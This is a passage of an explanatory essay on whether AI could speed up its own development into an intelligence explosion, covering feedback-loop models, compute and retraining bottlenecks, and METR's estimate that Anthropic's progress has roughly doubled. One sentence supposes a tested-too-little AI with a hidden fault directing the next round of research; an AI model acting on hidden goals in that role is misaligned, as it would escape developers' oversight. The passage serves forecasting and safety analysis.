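A single index cannot show whether AI is improving at everything or mainly at the narrow tasks that help build AI. AI needs only those narrow abilities to speed up its own development, so the broader abilities that the economy depends on could lag far behind.

If the growth equation holds with an exponent of 1.2, each tenfold gain in efficiency makes efficiency itself grow about 58 percent faster. But if, over that same tenfold gain, the broad capability added by each percent of efficiency falls by 40 percent, broad progress slows by about 5 percent (1.58 × 0.6 is about 0.95). Efficiency growth would then speed up inside the company with no visible effect on most of the economy.

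Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization problems, but abilities that are hard to test may need data that companies lack. AI could therefore bring a run of breakthroughs in mathematics, software and computational chemistry while progress stays slow in fields where results are harder to test.

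The gap might not last. A system searching only for better benchmark scores could find a method for learning from far fewer examples, or for continuing to learn after release. Either would help in almost every field. Such a method would be close to Byrnes's missing idea, except that narrow AI would find it.

### Loops through the wider economy

The analysis so far has held the number of chips fixed. In practice, more capable AI earns money, which buys chips, data and researchers. Davidson, Houlden and the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek model this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, an April 2026 working paper. Their model combines two kinds of feedback. Research in one field can make research in another more productive, for example if AI helps engineers design better chips. Higher output also pays for more research. In the model, the two together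 can make growth explosive even when ideas are getting harder to find.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also expect abundant AI to speed up ordinary production and progress in technologies outside AI. Changes in the wider economy would then help drive the acceleration as well as result from it.

Cunningham and colleagues use this approach to add economic feedback to their own model, in which the strengths of the loops add up. If the loop through algorithms has a strength of 0.56, economic loops need to add only 0.44 to bring the total to 1. If all of that came from revenue paying for training compute, and investment rose in step with revenue, one index point would have to raise revenue by about 7 percent. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which would be about enough if better models explained all of the increase. But revenue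 can also grow as customers learn what existing models can do, and investors' money pays for most of the companies' spending, so for now that spending depends more on expectations than on sales.

The economic loop counts only if better AI makes the stock of chips grow faster than it otherwise would. Steady growth in chips speeds up progress but does not change the threshold.

Economic loops also take longer to complete, because a company has to sell its services, raise money and wait for factories and power plants before it gets many more chips, so Cunningham and colleagues leave the larger ones out of their calibration. These loops could support an acceleration over years but matter much less for a takeoff of a few months.

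### Why the estimates disagree

Naam uses the Cunningham model to support the claim that the loop needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger, but Cunningham and colleagues' own estimate implies only about 1.8 times. The difference depends on how much useful research better AI adds. If AI makes people only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, rather than speeding them up fourfold, the same formula implies that the loop needs to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range.

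A METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues also supports a low figure. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but gained almost nothing after a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Each 1 percent speed-up from human contributors cost about $2,500, and their returns fell much more slowly as spending increased.

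The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas were similarly skeptical in November 2026. According to Smith's summary, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but show that each unit of it has cost more research money than the last. They also estimate a model of the feedback and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out. Every model in this debate assumes that ideas get harder to find, and costs would also rise in a takeoff where the supply of AI researchers grew faster than costs did.

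Much of the remaining disagreement comes from comparing times when AI does different shares of the research. When AI does only a small part, a better model adds little to the total effort. Cunningham and colleagues have a second formula that accounts for this. It multiplies AI labor's share of research spending by an estimate, between 0.15 and 0.3, of how much a one-point gain on the index is worth compared with running more copies of the AI. With returns to research at 1, the formula gives the following results.

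| AI labor's share of research spending | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1–0.2 |
| 25% | 0.24–0.49 |
| 50% | 0.49–0.98 |
| 100% | 0.98–1.95 |

If AI labor makes up one tenth of the spending, the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, as Naam claims. If it made up all of the spending, the case Eth and Davidson analyze, the loop would be at the threshold or well above it. Naam could therefore be right about 2026, and Eth and Davidson could be right about a later year. The estimate of what an index point is worth is old and combines two studies of different tasks, so the table is a better guide to how the answer changes with AI labor's share than to when the loop would cross the threshold.

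No AI company publishes its share. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in internal coding suggests that the share is rising quickly from a low level, but it cannot reach 100 percent as long as companies also have to pay for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took the rest.

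## Whether computing power and training time limit the speed

Even if better AI could supply enough research labor to keep progress accelerating, the AI researchers would need chips for their experiments and time to train each new model. The growth equation with a fixed exponent leaves out both limits. These limits matter most for the shortest takeoffs, because companies can add many chips in three years but hardly any in a week.

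### Why experiments need chips

Theory rarely shows in advance whether a change to an AI training method will help, so researchers have to test it. Good researchers waste fewer tests and stop hopeless ones early. But once that waste is gone, adding another million AI researchers might only make the wait for chips longer.

How much this slows progress depends on whether labor can stand in for compute. Economists call two inputs *substitutes* if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and *complements* if it cannot. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, Davidson examines the question with a standard formula that assumes a constant elasticity of substitution:

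Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*K* is the compute available for research, *L* is research labor, and *Y* is the pace of software progress. The weight α (alpha) sets the importance of compute, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below 0, a fixed supply of compute caps the pace of progress, however much labor is added. If ρ is 0 or higher, there is no cap, although extra labor may help less and less.

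Suppose compute stays at 1 and both inputs have a weight of one half. When ρ is negative and labor grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and the formula approaches (1/2)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 this is 2^5, so progress can never be more than 32 times as fast as it is now. The table gives the speed-up for various amounts of labor.

| ρ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited |
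|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Small differences in ρ therefore separate the main forecasts. Getting three years of progress from software in one year requires a sixfold speed-up, which is impossible if ρ is below about −0.39. The 2,000-fold speed-up at the end of the original AI 2027 forecast requires ρ to be above about −0.09.

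The ceiling also depends heavily on the weights. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the weight on compute roughly equals compute's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Giving compute a weight of two thirds, the remaining share, lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to about 8.

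A ceiling would also end any self-sustaining acceleration. Near the ceiling, adding AI researchers would barely speed up progress, so it could not offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Progress would then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an intelligence explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this fairly implausible.

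### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu also made the first estimate of how well labor and compute substitute for each other in AI research. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If compute is a good substitute for researchers, companies should have responded by buying much more of it per employee.

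The *elasticity of substitution* measures this response as the percentage rise in compute per employee when salaries rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. ρ is positive when the elasticity is above 1 and negative when it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute in two ways and got opposite answers. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.6, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes. When they counted experiments close in size to a company's largest models, on the assumption that bigger models need bigger tests, it was −0.1. The elasticity cannot be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

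The answers differ because computing got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. Suppose the price of computing falls by a third, but a company's main model takes four times as much compute to train. A test at 1 percent of the model's size then costs about 2.7 times as much as before. Both compute and near-frontier experiments took a growing share of spending, which is typical of substitutes when the price is falling, as it was for compute, and of complements when the price is rising, as it was for the experiments.

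The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu did not have figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Another estimate for that year is that OpenAI's experiments used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs. A constant error would have little effect, but if the ratio changed over the decade, it could distort both results, especially the second. Even the first result depends on how compute prices are calculated. With a different method, the elasticity falls from 2.6 to 0.89, which is just low enough to imply complements rather than substitutes.

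Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Why the limit may be weak

Estimates of ρ from other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between roughly 2 and 100. Writers at Epoch AI used a value of about −0.4, from American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would end early. Davidson thinks AI research is more flexible than manufacturing and that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

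The industrial estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by a factor of thousands or millions, far outside the range in which anyone has tested the formula. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey in which the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

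Companies can also reorganize. Over long periods, economies behave as if ρ were close to 0, perhaps because firms invent production methods that use whatever they have in abundance. People take years to develop such methods, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI could do it in days or weeks. It might run smaller experiments, improve the software around existing models, or find another approach that uses few chips. Progress would stall only if a lack of compute blocked every such approach.

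Davidson also objects that chips are only a means of running experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Skeptics answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that efficiency doesn't make more of those possible. But training runs have for a decade grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of these large experiments has fallen. Davidson argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if such experiments were essential, and it did not.

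That argument assumes progress in algorithms was separate from the growth in training runs. If larger runs made the algorithms more valuable, progress could have stayed fast even with fewer large experiments.

Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible. At ρ = −1, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would only double the pace of progress. Davidson's view is partly a judgment based on conversations with AI researchers. METR's estimate that development at Anthropic has already about doubled in speed is evidence against the lowest ceilings, but it is consistent with a tenfold or thirtyfold ceiling.

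Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Davidson thinks a ρ of −0.2 makes little difference early in an intelligence explosion. But by the formula, a thousand times as much labor speeds up progress 32-fold at ρ = 0 and only tenfold at ρ = −0.2. A government would notice that difference, because it could lengthen a takeoff from four months to a year.

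### Algorithms that need large training runs

Even many small experiments may not be enough. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found that most past gains in algorithmic efficiency came from methods that help large training runs much more than small ones.

An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the gain came from by taking a small modern transformer, replaced its improvements with older methods, and measuring how much more compute it needed for the same result. Most of the changes individually raised efficiency less than twofold. All of them together, including the transformer design itself, made training only 7.9 times as efficient at small scale. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, which is too high because the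 effects of some improvements partly overlap.

They then trained models of different sizes to compare the transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If the trend continued up to the large training runs of 2023, the switch to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of several hundred.

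A better balance between model size and training data also helped more at large scale. Measured on a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. For a very small training run, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than hardware did.

So a company can make algorithmic progress partly by buying chips. Compared with LSTMs, modern transformers appear to become 63 percent more efficient each year when training runs grow about fourfold a year. If the runs grew only 2.6-fold a year, the same relationship would give efficiency growth of about 39 percent. If the runs stopped growing, efficiency would stop growing too until someone found a new method. Compared with earlier transformers, the same sequence of models shows no growth in efficiency.

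Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Beyond that point, better algorithms add nothing without more chips. A million AI researchers could reach this limit quickly, but they couldn't raise capability further until they had more compute.

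Scale dependence also makes discoveries harder. If the best ideas look mediocre in small tests, AI researchers cannot replace one large experiment with a thousand small ones, as Davidson hopes they can.

However, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated far beyond their experiments. The largest model they trained had 29 million parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, and they extended the trend to training runs of about 10^22 operations. They did not test different training data, and their study stops in 2023, before companies began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. Most of the Claude models of 2026 improved without very large training runs, which suggests that newer gains may depend less on scale. AI working with fixed hardware might also find methods that suit that hardware.

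### How fast the supply of chips is growing

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Growth is also uneven. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the computing power of the Google-designed chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

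Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips, both of which newer hardware improves. Research labor could therefore become abundant faster than the compute to test its ideas, which is when a negative ρ matters.

The compute used to train notable AI models has grown even faster, by about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, a site that publishes data on global trends. If the largest training runs kept that pace while the world's chips increased 2.6-fold a year, the runs' share of all computing power would rise tenfold in less than five years. Companies would eventually have to let the runs grow more slowly or make them last longer. Longer runs would delay the next round of improvement.

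A laboratory can also move chips from serving customers to research. If research already uses a third of its chips, this could triple its research compute, but only once and at the cost of most of its revenue. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, which makes moving the chips more expensive.

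At 2.6-fold growth a year, the stock of computing power rises about 2 percent in a week, 8 percent in a month and 18-fold in three years. A takeoff of weeks would therefore have to use existing chips, while one lasting several years would get a large boost from new hardware.

### Rounds of improvement

Training time limits speed as well as chips do, because an improved AI cannot help with research until it has been trained. In the usual growth equation, every small gain speeds up research immediately. Ord examines what happens when gains instead arrive in separate rounds, each with its own generation time.

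Suppose capability starts at 1, each round takes three months, and each round adds the square of current capability. Capability reaches 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over the first year, and passes three million three months later. The number of digits roughly doubles every round, so growth eventually overtakes any exponential. But capability is finite on every date, because only a finite number of rounds have finished and each has added a finite amount. The corresponding continuous equation reaches infinity after three months, when the version with rounds has only reached 2.

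With a fixed generation time, growth can be faster than exponential, but it cannot have a vertical asymptote, a date at which capability becomes infinite. That would require the rounds to shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. For example, if the first round takes 100 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into 200 days. Capability would then become infinite even if each round added only the same small amount.

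Real rounds cannot keep shrinking like this. If a round can never take less than ten days, the company completes five rounds by day 200, instead of infinitely many, and 21 by the end of the year. If each round doubles efficiency, the total gain is still about two-millionfold, compared with eightfold if every round had taken 100 days. In practice, the minimum length of a round matters far more than whether the curve has an asymptote.

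Ord thinks progress would probably speed up while rounds got shorter, then continue at a much faster exponential rate once they could get no shorter, and finally level off as AI neared some limit. Observers could not tell from a rising growth rate which limit lay ahead. If some measure of capability grew by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but never become infinite.

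Measurements over a limited period cannot prove or rule out an explosion in the strict mathematical sense. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times. He also stresses that rounds of fixed length do not make AI progress safe. If automation made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

### How long training and testing take

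A change to the software that gives a model its tools and instructions can take effect within seconds. Better methods for a model's main training take months to have an effect, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. Ord expects that the shortest cycles of improvement will soon stop producing gains if the model itself stays the same.

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates that a leading model takes about three months to train and that major models come out one to two years apart. Davidson argues that retraining would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, because companies can use better algorithms to train faster. A method that is twice as efficient can produce an equally capable model in half the time. If software efficiency would otherwise have to double five times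 for the pace of research to double, a sixth doubling could be used to halve the training time, and the acceleration would take only about 20 percent longer.

That estimate assumes companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up. The delay is much larger if AI takes over research while runs still last months. Davidson modeled this case with software initially improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how long the model takes to reach infinity, which here just marks the end of the explosion.

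| Doublings of software needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

If the first training run takes 100 days, an intelligence explosion takes more than ten months unless the acceleration is extremely strong. Even these times may be too short, because the model allows training time to shrink without limit, an assumption that Ord rejects.

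Forethought's model also leaves out testing. Before a company relies on a new AI to direct research, it needs to check that the system is better and will do what its developers want. Automated tests may take only hours, but checking whether an AI can run a month-long project takes as long as the AI needs to finish it. Companies could skip such tests to save time, but they would risk letting a system with a hidden fault direct the next round of research.

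Training runs can get shorter as efficiency improves. Cutting a run from 100 days to ten takes a tenfold gain, provided that the company uses none of it to make the model more capable and can split the work among enough chips. Cutting it to one day takes a hundredfold gain. If efficiency triples every year, that would take more than four years, but at ten times the pace it would take five months. Companies would also need better training data, which AI would have to produce itself once it surpasses human experts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* concludes that this need for data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

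### What a takeoff of days would require

Suppose a takeoff requires algorithms to become a thousand times as efficient. This is modest compared with the millionfold gain in effective compute in Davidson and Houlden's example of superintelligent researchers. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, as it has recently, a thousandfold gain takes 6.3 years. The table shows what a faster gain would require on a fixed number of chips, in ten rounds that each double efficiency. It weights labor and compute equally and doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

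| Length of takeoff | Speed-up needed | Research labor needed if ρ = −0.2 | Length of each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 times | 14 times as much | 73 days |
| 6 months | 13 times | 2,700 times as much | 18 days |
| 1 week | 330 times | no amount is enough | 17 hours |

The two-year case needs rounds only slightly shorter than the training runs of 2025. The six-month case is much more demanding but possible if AI labor is abundant and companies have already shortened their training. The one-week case requires ρ to be above about −0.12. Even at ρ = 0, where compute imposes no ceiling, the company would need about 100,000 times as much research labor. It would also have to invent, train and test a better system every 17 hours.

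A takeoff could avoid these constraints if most of the gains needed no retraining, for example if AI found much better ways to use existing models. Davidson thinks such gains could be large enough for a very fast takeoff, while Ord's view of short loops implies that they would soon run out. The other possibility is Byrnes's scenario, in which a new kind of AI goes from unimpressive to superintelligent during a single training run on available hardware, so the number of rounds would hardly matter.

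## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

How soon companies reach these limits depends partly on how much AI already speeds up their research. Until November 2026, most of the evidence came from staff surveys, counts of code and other figures that the companies chose to publish. METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on internal data that no outside group had seen before.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

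METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

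METR estimated that progress had become twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in that one year as in the previous two.

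This result depends heavily on models that Anthropic never released. METR knew when most employees had gained access to each one, so it could place them on the same timeline as the public models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress at the old pace. The recent internal models make a lasting change in pace more plausible. They also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card, the document that Anthropic publishes with a new model. METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

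The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate varies because "twice as fast" depends on how the index spaces easy and hard tasks, which is an example of the problem that *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes.

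The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the combined trend misleading instead. The choice of benchmarks also matters. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's index. If so, Anthropic's index would be a better guide to AI research but a worse guide to AI in general.

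METR also relied on evidence other than the index. The evidence Anthropic redacted includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

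METR disclosed two possible conflicts of interest. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR's willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Neither gives much reason to think that METR exaggerated. The larger problem is that outsiders can conclude little more from the benchmark analysis alone than that the pace is now between 1.1 and 3 times what it was. To narrow that range to about twice the earlier pace, they have to trust METR's reading of private data.

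### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration is about the pace in October 2026. It doesn't cover the whole year's gain, because METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use. The same calculation gives 1.2 for METR's low figure of 1.3, and 2.6 for its high figure of 3.

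METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but other causes remain possible. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. Anthropic had also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which makes any later speedup look larger. Progress has accelerated before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that several measures clearly accelerated, and the acceleration seems to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method could have had a similar effect at Anthropic.

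For now, AI mostly helps people do research. One researcher said staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting such contributions could come soon.

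### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, argues that a doubling of total progress means AI has sped up research labor by much more than a factor of two, because labor is only one of the inputs to AI progress. Similarly, Linch (2026) writes in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that physicists at Los Alamos who thought twice as fast would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time, because they also needed materials and equipment.

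Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the increase in labor in three steps:

1. **Algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.** Cotra assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. Suppose algorithms and compute used to contribute one unit of progress each. Doubling the total takes four units, of which compute still supplies one, so algorithms must supply three. If algorithms had supplied two thirds of the old progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra continues with a range of 2 to 3.
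2. **Research labor must rise 4- to 9-fold.** Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labor. Cotra uses the formula from the discussion of compute bottlenecks with ρ = 0, gives both inputs equal weight, and assumes no extra growth in experiment compute. The pace of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labor. Doubling it takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times.
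3. **By now, the increase may need to be about tenfold.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. If holding the old pace required research effort to double every year, holding twice that pace would require it to quadruple. The human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to fill a gap that keeps widening.

Cotra calls the final figure very uncertain. The middle step alone could change it a lot. The table shows this for different values of ρ, which measures how easily labor can replace compute.

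| ρ | Labor needed to double algorithmic progress | Labor needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 times | 9 times |
| −0.2 | 4.5 times | 12 times |
| −0.5 | 5.8 times | 42 times |
| −1 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

The range also depends on the weight given to labor. If labor counted for two thirds instead of half, with ρ still at 0, the range would be about 3 to 5 times. If it counted for one third, which is closer to salaries' share of the cost of training models, the range would be 8 to 27 times.

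Cotra compares a tenfold increase to a time warp in which every Anthropic researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate work and have to coordinate. If researchers do the same mix of work as before, a tenfold speed-up requires that the tasks AI doesn't accelerate, including meetings and thinking about results, took up no more than a tenth of their old working day.

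Part of the increase may come from using compute more efficiently. AI can make training code run faster or help researchers stop hopeless experiments early, so the same chips can do more. If this made experiment compute go 1.5 times as far, the second step would need only 2.7 to 6 times the labor. METR's doubling could then be correct even if researchers are working far less than ten times as fast.

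Cotra cites as support reports from Anthropic staff that their most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. That figure is the average from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. The figure's agreement with Cotra's estimate means little because different assumptions could change that estimate to 3 or 27.

### The extrapolation to superintelligence within a year

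Cotra's larger claim is that the acceleration could compound. More capable AI would speed up researchers further, so they would produce the next model sooner, and that model would speed them up again. Cotra writes that if this happens, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

A rough version of the calculation shows how much depends on compounding. Lifland and colleagues assume in one of their forecasts that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.2 times the historical rate in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November. The table continues from there in three ways and gives progress in years at the historical rate.

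| What happens after November 2026 | Pace in November 2027 | Progress made in those 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| The pace stays the same | 1.7 times | 1.7 years |
| The pace rises by another 0.5 every six months | 2.7 times | 2.2 years |
| The extra pace due to AI grows 3.5-fold every six months, as it did from May to November | 9.6 times | 4.1 years |

In the compounding case, Anthropic would make six years of progress in about 14 months. In Davidson and Houlden's example, that much progress was enough to turn expert-level AI researchers into tens of millions of superintelligent ones. The other two cases start from the same estimate of today's speed-up, but the same progress would take more than two years.

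Two data points are a weak basis for a growth rate, especially when both are uncertain. If the true figure for November were 1.3, the extra pace would have grown 1.5-fold in six months instead of 3.5-fold, and the extrapolation would give much longer than one year.

The compounding could also stop. Much of the present speed-up may come from automated coding, which is largely a one-time gain because once writing code takes almost no time, making it even faster hardly helps. Researchers would then spend most of their time choosing projects and interpreting results, and progress would speed up again only if AI took over that work too. A shortage of chips for experiments could limit the speed-up, and each new model would still take time to train. The companies could also decide to slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to do on September 12.

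METR found no obvious bottlenecks, which supports Cotra's view, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this finding covers only the next year. Anthropic redacted the details behind it, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly the evidence rules out a bottleneck in choosing or testing experiments.

### The companies' own figures

Anthropic's safety policy, in force since July 2026, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." Anthropic meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. A public statement that progress is slightly above or below double that earlier rate therefore has consequences for the company.

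In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace. It was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026). The private version of the report gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speed-up, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said that exceeding two "seems plausible." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

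In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra reads METR's results as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

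Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research Claude leads under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26 percent in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. If that trend continued, Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027. However, Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate. Sorting work into categories can also exaggerate a change, because a modest improvement in the AI can move many projects from "led by a person" to "led by Claude". And the projects Claude leads may matter less than the ones people kept for themselves.

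The amount of code produced has risen even faster. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. By the third quarter, the figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's October report on a securities filing. The two baselines differ, but code per engineer must have grown several-fold in about three months. Nothing in METR's data suggests that research sped up nearly that much.

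Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the code is as good and as concise as before 2025. This is a personal view that some of Kwa's colleagues dispute. Output rises less than code because coding is only part of a researcher's work. For example, if coding has a weight of one third in a researcher's output and the rest of the work is unchanged, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the output. With 45 times the code, output is about 3.6 times as high, well short of Cotra's ten. To reach ten, AI would have to help a great deal with the rest of the job, or coding would have to matter more than this example assumes.

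In Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025. Eleven months later, Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware. Claude also succeeded on 76 percent of the hardest, least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These are large gains on parts of the research process, but the speed test is a small exercise, so its result does not mean that Anthropic's real training runs became 52 times as fast.

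The OpenAI figures Naam cites show the same gap between activity and results. Token use per researcher rose far more than the number of experiments did.

These figures call for caution because Anthropic chose which ones to publish, nobody audited them, and the June report came out days after the company filed to go public. Rapid progress appeals to investors, but a doubling also crosses a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy, so the company had reasons both to overstate and to understate its progress. METR judged that Anthropic's public statements in August erred on the low side.

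### Trials and surveys of productivity

In the most careful experiment on AI and programming, METR studied experienced open-source developers working with and without AI tools and found that using AI slowed them down by 20 percent. The data are from February to June 2025, so the result describes tools that are now several generations old.

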